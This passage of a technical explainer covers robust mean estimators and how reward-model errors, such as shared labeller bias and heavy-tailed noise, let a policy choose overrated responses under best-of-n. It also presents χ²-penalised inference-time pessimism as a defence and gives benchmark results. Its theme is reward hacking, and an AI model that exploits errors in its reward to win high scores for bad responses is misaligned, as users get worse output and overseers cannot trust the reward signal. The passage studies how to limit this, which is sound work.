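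Catoni's 2012 estimator nearly matches the light-tailed margin. The ordinary average is the number y for which the differences between the observations and y add up to zero. Catoni's estimator first passes each difference through a function that grows only logarithmically for large values. With 99 observations of 0 and one of 1,000, and settings suited to a risk of 0.01%, the estimate is about 0.25, whereas the ordinary average is 10. *Beyond Catoni* (2023) gives the margin as (1 + ξ) · σ · √(2 log(4/δ)/n) for any constant ξ > 0, provided n is large enough, where σ is the noise's standard deviation. Without the factor 1 + ξ, the margin is 0.35 and 0.46 for the first two rows of the table. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) notes that Catoni's estimator requires the variance in advance and, like the median of means, depends on the chosen risk level. A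 later estimator by Lee and Valiant achieves the same leading constant without needing the variance in advance, according to *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis* (2026).

If the variance is infinite, the margin necessarily shrinks more slowly. For example, if only moments up to order 1.5 are finite, Bubeck and colleagues' margin is proportional to n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many observations, compared with four times as many when the variance is finite.

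### Labels that confirm an error

All these estimators assume that errors in different observations are independent and average zero. If the same error X persists across observations, their average converges to V + X instead of V.

Suppose a bad response has a true value of 0, but a shared bias makes labellers rate it 3 on average. A good response has a true value of 2.8, and labellers rate it correctly on average. Individual ratings have light-tailed noise with variance 1, and we allow a 0.01% chance that each lower bound exceeds the response's expected rating. With 10,000 ratings, the good response has a lower bound of about 2.76. With 100 ratings, the bad response has a lower bound of about 2.57, so the policy correctly prefers the good one. If we then collect 10,000 ratings of the bad response, the margin subtracted from its average rating shrinks from 0.43 to 0.043, its lower bound rises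 to about 2.96, and the policy switches to the bad response.

Robust estimators don't change this outcome. A persistent error is present in every block, so the median of means is too high as well. Truncation might discard the error if it is enormous, but it would also discard a real reward of the same size.

This limit also applies to Zhu and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the labels follow the true reward. If labellers prefer long answers for no good reason, the fitted weight on length converges on their preference and its margin shrinks to zero. The bound does protect against persistent errors caused by too little data. In the four-response example, one unlucky label created such an error, and the wide margin stopped the policy from exploiting it. More comparisons between B and C would correct that error.

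### Best-of-n and the χ² bound

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, take the reward model as given and assume nothing about the source of its errors. They measure its accuracy by ε², the average of X² over responses from the base policy, so ε² includes persistent errors as well as noise.

They bound the loss of best-of-n relative to a policy that gives good responses. Apart from constants and logarithms, the bound is

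C/n + √(n · ε²),

where C is the average of π/π₀ under that comparison policy and rewards lie between 0 and 1. C is large if the base policy rarely gives good responses. Drawing more responses makes it more likely that the sample contains a good one, which reduces the first term. But it also increases the chance of finding an overrated one, which raises the second. With ε = 0.01, the second term is 0.1 for n = 100 and 1, the entire range of the reward, for n = 10,000.

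Even with the best n, the loss can be of order ε^(2/3), or 0.046 for ε = 0.01. No method can guarantee a loss below √(C · ε²)/4, and Huang and colleagues show that a penalty on χ² divergence achieves this rate. (Best-of-n also achieves it, apart from a logarithmic factor, when no response is much more common under the comparison policy than under the base policy.) The χ² divergence is the average squared change in probability ratio:

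χ² = E_π₀[(π/π₀ − 1)²].

Huang and colleagues include a factor of ½ in their definition, which this formula omits.

To see why the χ² divergence limits the damage, write the change in average error as

E_π[X] − E_π₀[X] = E_π₀[(π/π₀ − 1) · (X − E_π₀[X])] ≤ √(χ² · Var(X)).

The inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and Var(X) is the variance of the error under the base policy. Since V = U − X, it also gives a lower bound on the policy's average true value:

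E_π[V] ≥ E_π[U] − E_π₀[X] − √(χ² · Var(X)).

This is a lower confidence bound for the whole policy, and its margin widens as the policy moves towards responses the base policy rarely gives.

Huang and colleagues assume bounded rewards, but the inequality also holds for heavy-tailed errors with finite variance. Suppose the error has the Pareto tail P(X > x) = 1/x³ for x ≥ 1, whose variance is 0.75. A policy that gives errors above 1,000 with a probability of 1% raises the average error by about 15 at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. A policy that gives errors above 1 million once in 100,000 responses raises it by the same amount at about 0.0003 nats. The χ² divergences of these policies are 100,000 and 100 million, so a χ² limit of 0.1 excludes both. Under that limit, no policy can raise the average error by more than about 0.27. If the tail is 1/x² instead, the variance is infinite and the inequality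 gives no finite bound.

The developer also has to know the size of the errors. An error of 1,000 on one response in a million adds 1 to ε², but a test on 10,000 responses would miss it 99% of the time. If the test labels share the reward model's bias, the estimate of ε² will be too low even in a large sample.

### Pessimism at inference time

Huang and colleagues' algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, applies the χ² penalty without further training. It draws n responses and gives each one the weight

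max[0, (U − λ)/β],

where β is the penalty coefficient and the algorithm chooses λ so that the weights average 1. It then goes through the responses, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts.

These weights grow linearly with the score, whereas the weights under a KL penalty grow exponentially. Suppose that of 100 responses, 90 score 0, nine good ones score 2, and a bad one scores 10 by mistake. With β = 1, λ is −0.72 and the weights for the three scores are 0.72, 2.72 and 10.72, so the algorithm returns the bad response about 11% of the time. Exponential weights with the same β would return it 99% of the time, and best-of-n would always choose it. With β = 0.1, the linear weights return it 82% of the time, so this defence also depends on a large enough β.

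For a fixed β, the theoretical guarantee doesn't weaken as n increases. The number of samples needed is roughly proportional to 1/β when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Simulating the KL-penalised policy by the same method can take about e^(1/β) samples, which is about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), the mathematics and chemistry questions from a multiple-choice benchmark (MMLU), and harder mathematics problems (MATH). The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, with up to 8,192 responses per question. Each cell lists the pessimistic algorithm's result first and best-of-n's second.

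| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
| Gemma (2B) | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| Llama (3B) | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| ArmoRM (7B) | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

The pessimistic algorithm did better than best-of-n in eight of the twelve comparisons, but many of the differences are within the margin of error. The clearest gain is on GSM8K with the weakest reward model, where best-of-n made the language model less accurate than it was without selection. The setup also favours the pessimistic algorithm, since Huang and colleagues reported its results for the best β but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n.

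They suspect that the gains are small because every answer in these tests is either right or wrong. An ideal policy then spreads its probability over the correct answers in the same proportions as the base policy, and their theory predicts that best-of-n is nearly optimal in this case. They expect a larger difference when the evaluation also covers the quality of the reasoning, but they left that evaluation to future work.
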